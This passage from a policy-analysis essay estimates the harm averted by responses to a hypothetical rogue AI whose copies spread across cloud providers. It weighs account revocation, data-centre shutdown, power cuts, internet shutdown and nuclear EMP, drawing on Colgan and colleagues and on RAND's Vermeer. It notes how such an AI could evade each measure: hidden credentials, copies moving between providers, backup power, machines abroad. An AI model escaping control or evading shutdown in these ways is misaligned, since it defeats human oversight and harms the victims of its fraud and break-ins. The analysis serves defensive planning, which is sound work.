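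A reduction of 0.038 percentage points is about 1 in 2,600. As with the airport scanners, researchers couldn't tell from records whether the response had achieved it. If the true risk from each such population were 0.038%, they would have to watch about 7,900 populations that nobody stopped to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it rules out only rates above about three a year.

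An estimate of this risk has to come from other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and expert judgement about how an escape would unfold. That evidence may be a good reason to act. But the $120 million and the remaining $380 million shouldn't be reported as a single benefit of $500 million, because readers could think the larger part was counted when it is a judgement.

### A plan for measuring the effect

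Much of the work of counting prevented harm would have to happen before an emergency. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for signs of lost control so that people can prepare to intervene. Both proposals are mainly meant to prevent or understand incidents, but the same records could supply a baseline if they included harm to victims.

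Developers, cloud providers and outside analysts should first agree on which kinds of harm to count, how to value each event and what comparison to use. They should also decide in advance how many weeks to measure the effect for, which the booter researchers did not do. For example, they could measure it over the 12 weeks after the first provider acts.

To establish a baseline, providers could publish weekly totals of unauthorised computing, and banks and police could do the same for fraud and break-ins. Before any escape, these totals would consist almost entirely of ordinary crime, but they would show how much the numbers normally vary. They should cover at least two years, and preferably include at least three Christmas periods.

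If copies of a rogue AI spread across several cloud providers, the response could begin at some providers and reach the others later. Choosing the order at random would prevent officials from starting with the easiest cases. The providers still waiting would serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one if copies moved to them.

Suppose ten providers each host 500 copies of a rogue AI, and five of them act. Of the 2,500 copies at those five, 1,000 stop running, 1,000 move to the other providers and 500 remain. The providers that acted now have 500 copies and the others have 3,500. Comparing the two groups suggests that the response removed 3,000 copies, three times the true number. Analysts should therefore track the total as well as the difference between groups, and look for copies that changed provider.

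Defenders would also need something like a sinkhole. If copies of the AI rely on particular accounts, addresses or payment services, defenders can take control of those and count the copies that still try to use them. This count would include only the copies defenders can see, and they should record it separately from the count of victims. When the two disagree, the count of victims is the better guide to harm.

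To track replacement, analysts need a count that doesn't depend on which model is responsible. Copies of a different model might carry on the same fraud, or human criminals might take over the computers once they were free. Since Emotet took most of a year to return, analysts should follow the count for at least a year.

Finally, someone other than the responders should publish the estimate, along with the method and any abandoned analyses. METR's work at OpenAI is a partial precedent. METR took no payment, and it stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it noted. But the investigation focused mostly on one week in July and began only after the damage. To estimate averted harm, an outsider needs access to the baseline beforehand and to the counts for months afterwards.

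A plan like this might produce an estimate at the highest level of the credibility scale, but only for the countable harm.

### When waiting to measure costs too much

The main objection to experimenting during an emergency is that copies left running for comparison continue to do harm, which may outweigh the value of what officials learn.

The invented population shows when this is true. Suppose a permanent fix will be ready in 12 weeks, the population isn't growing, and a temporary response costs $60 million, or $30 million for each half of the providers. Officials don't know whether the copies will stay away or return after three weeks. They can act at every provider now, or act at half of them and decide about the rest after seeing what happens.

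| What the copies do | Net benefit of acting everywhere now | Net benefit of acting in two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | $60 million | $45 million |
| Return after three weeks | −$30 million | −$15 million |

If the copies stay away, acting in stages costs $15 million, because half of them remain active for three more weeks. If they return, it saves $15 million, because officials cancel the second half. Staging is therefore worthwhile only if a quick return is more likely than not. (This ignores what officials would learn for the next emergency, which might be worth a good deal.)

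Adding a very small risk of catastrophe changes the answer. Suppose the copies have a 1 in 100,000 chance each week of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, and that stopping some of them lowers the risk in proportion. This adds $10 million a week to the expected loss, as much as all the countable harm. Staging the response then costs $30 million if the copies stay away and saves nothing if they return, so officials should act everywhere at once.

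Researchers could not detect a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100,000 a week from incident records. To rule it out with 95% confidence, they would need almost 6,000 years without a catastrophe. The decision to delay must therefore depend on what the copies are able to do. A few weeks' delay at some providers may well be safe if a weak model is only mining cryptocurrency, but it probably isn't if the model can break into hospitals or power companies.

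The objection rules out deliberate delay in serious cases, but analysts can still measure the effect of the response. Providers will rarely all act within the same hour, and recording when each one acted takes almost no effort. Analysts could use those differences in timing as a rough substitute for planned stages. The estimate would be less reliable, since a provider that acts quickly may also have better security and fewer copies of the AI to begin with. Analysts can also record a baseline, agree on a method and follow up later without delaying the response.

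### What counted harm can justify

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a rogue AI in six steps, from monitoring to cutting off electricity. They don't estimate what the steps would cost in the main part of their argument, but they call a power cut "the least precise and costliest". They also give a reason why each step could fail, which matters as much as its cost.

| Response | Why it might fail | Who else would bear costs |
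|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Few people |
| Disconnecting it voluntarily and revoking its passwords and keys | It has others that nobody knows about | Customers cut off by mistake |
| Shutting down the model | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control | The model's other users |
| Shutting down the data centre | The operator refuses or can't be reached | Other customers in the building |
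| Forcing networks to disconnect it | Some route remains open, or the legal powers prove inadequate | Other users of those networks |
| Cutting off grid power | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad | Other electricity customers |

Counting the harm prevented can often justify the cheaper steps. If closing the stolen accounts of all 5,000 hypothetical copies took 50 people a week at $4,000 each, it would cost $200,000. The copies cause more harm than that in four hours. Even if most of them returned within days, closing the accounts would probably prevent more harm than it cost.

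Shutting down a data centre could also pass the test. In the Brown University scenario, the agent runs in a building where many companies rent space for their servers. Suppose 200 other customers each lose $50,000 a day during a five-day shutdown, or $50 million in total. At $650,000 per victim, the shutdown must spare 77 organisations to justify that cost. That seems possible if the agent has already entered a few hundred, though losses those organisations have already suffered don't count.

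A developer's decision to pause training is harder to defend by counting recorded harm alone. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after the disclosures about government websites. The recorded harm by then consisted of several break-ins and failed attempts, with no published financial losses. The pause may have been wise, but the case for it presumably depended mostly on what more capable models might do.

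An analyst must also allow for the chance that a power cut won't work. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue system's power fast enough. They add that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so there are also many smaller, less visible sites to search. If a power cut had a one-in-five chance of stopping the agent in their scenario, the expected benefit would be at most $39 million of the $195 million, and the neighbours would lose electricity whether or not the cut worked.

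In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. One is a global internet shutdown, which Vermeer thinks would be extremely hard to carry out because traffic can take so many routes, including satellites and private cables. Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause massive economic harm but doesn't estimate the amount.

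A rough estimate shows that the harm we can count doesn't justify shutting down the internet. The world produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day. If a shutdown stopped a tenth of that, it would cost $30 billion a day, as much as the 5,000 hypothetical copies would cost in nearly 58 years. If the only benefit were a lower risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, each day offline would have to reduce that risk by three percentage points to break even. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it, without using the internet to coordinate. They would also lose most of the fraud reports, provider logs and sinkhole counts that could show whether the shutdown was working.

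Vermeer also discusses releasing simpler AI tools, either to hunt down the rogue copies or to spread and use up the computing power that the copies need. The idea is speculative, and the tools could themselves escape control. If the tools meant to use up computing power occupy as many hijacked computers as the copies did, the computers' owners are no better off, and the only harm averted is the fraud and break-ins the copies would have committed.

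The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary building materials provide some shielding and the only real test would be to carry out the detonations.

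Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate. If the response raised the chance of a $100 trillion nuclear war by one percentage point, that alone would cancel the benefit of preventing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The detonations would also damage electricity and communications, which might hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI. Vermeer concludes that such an attack would make sense only against an existential threat, and doubts that it would be viable even then.
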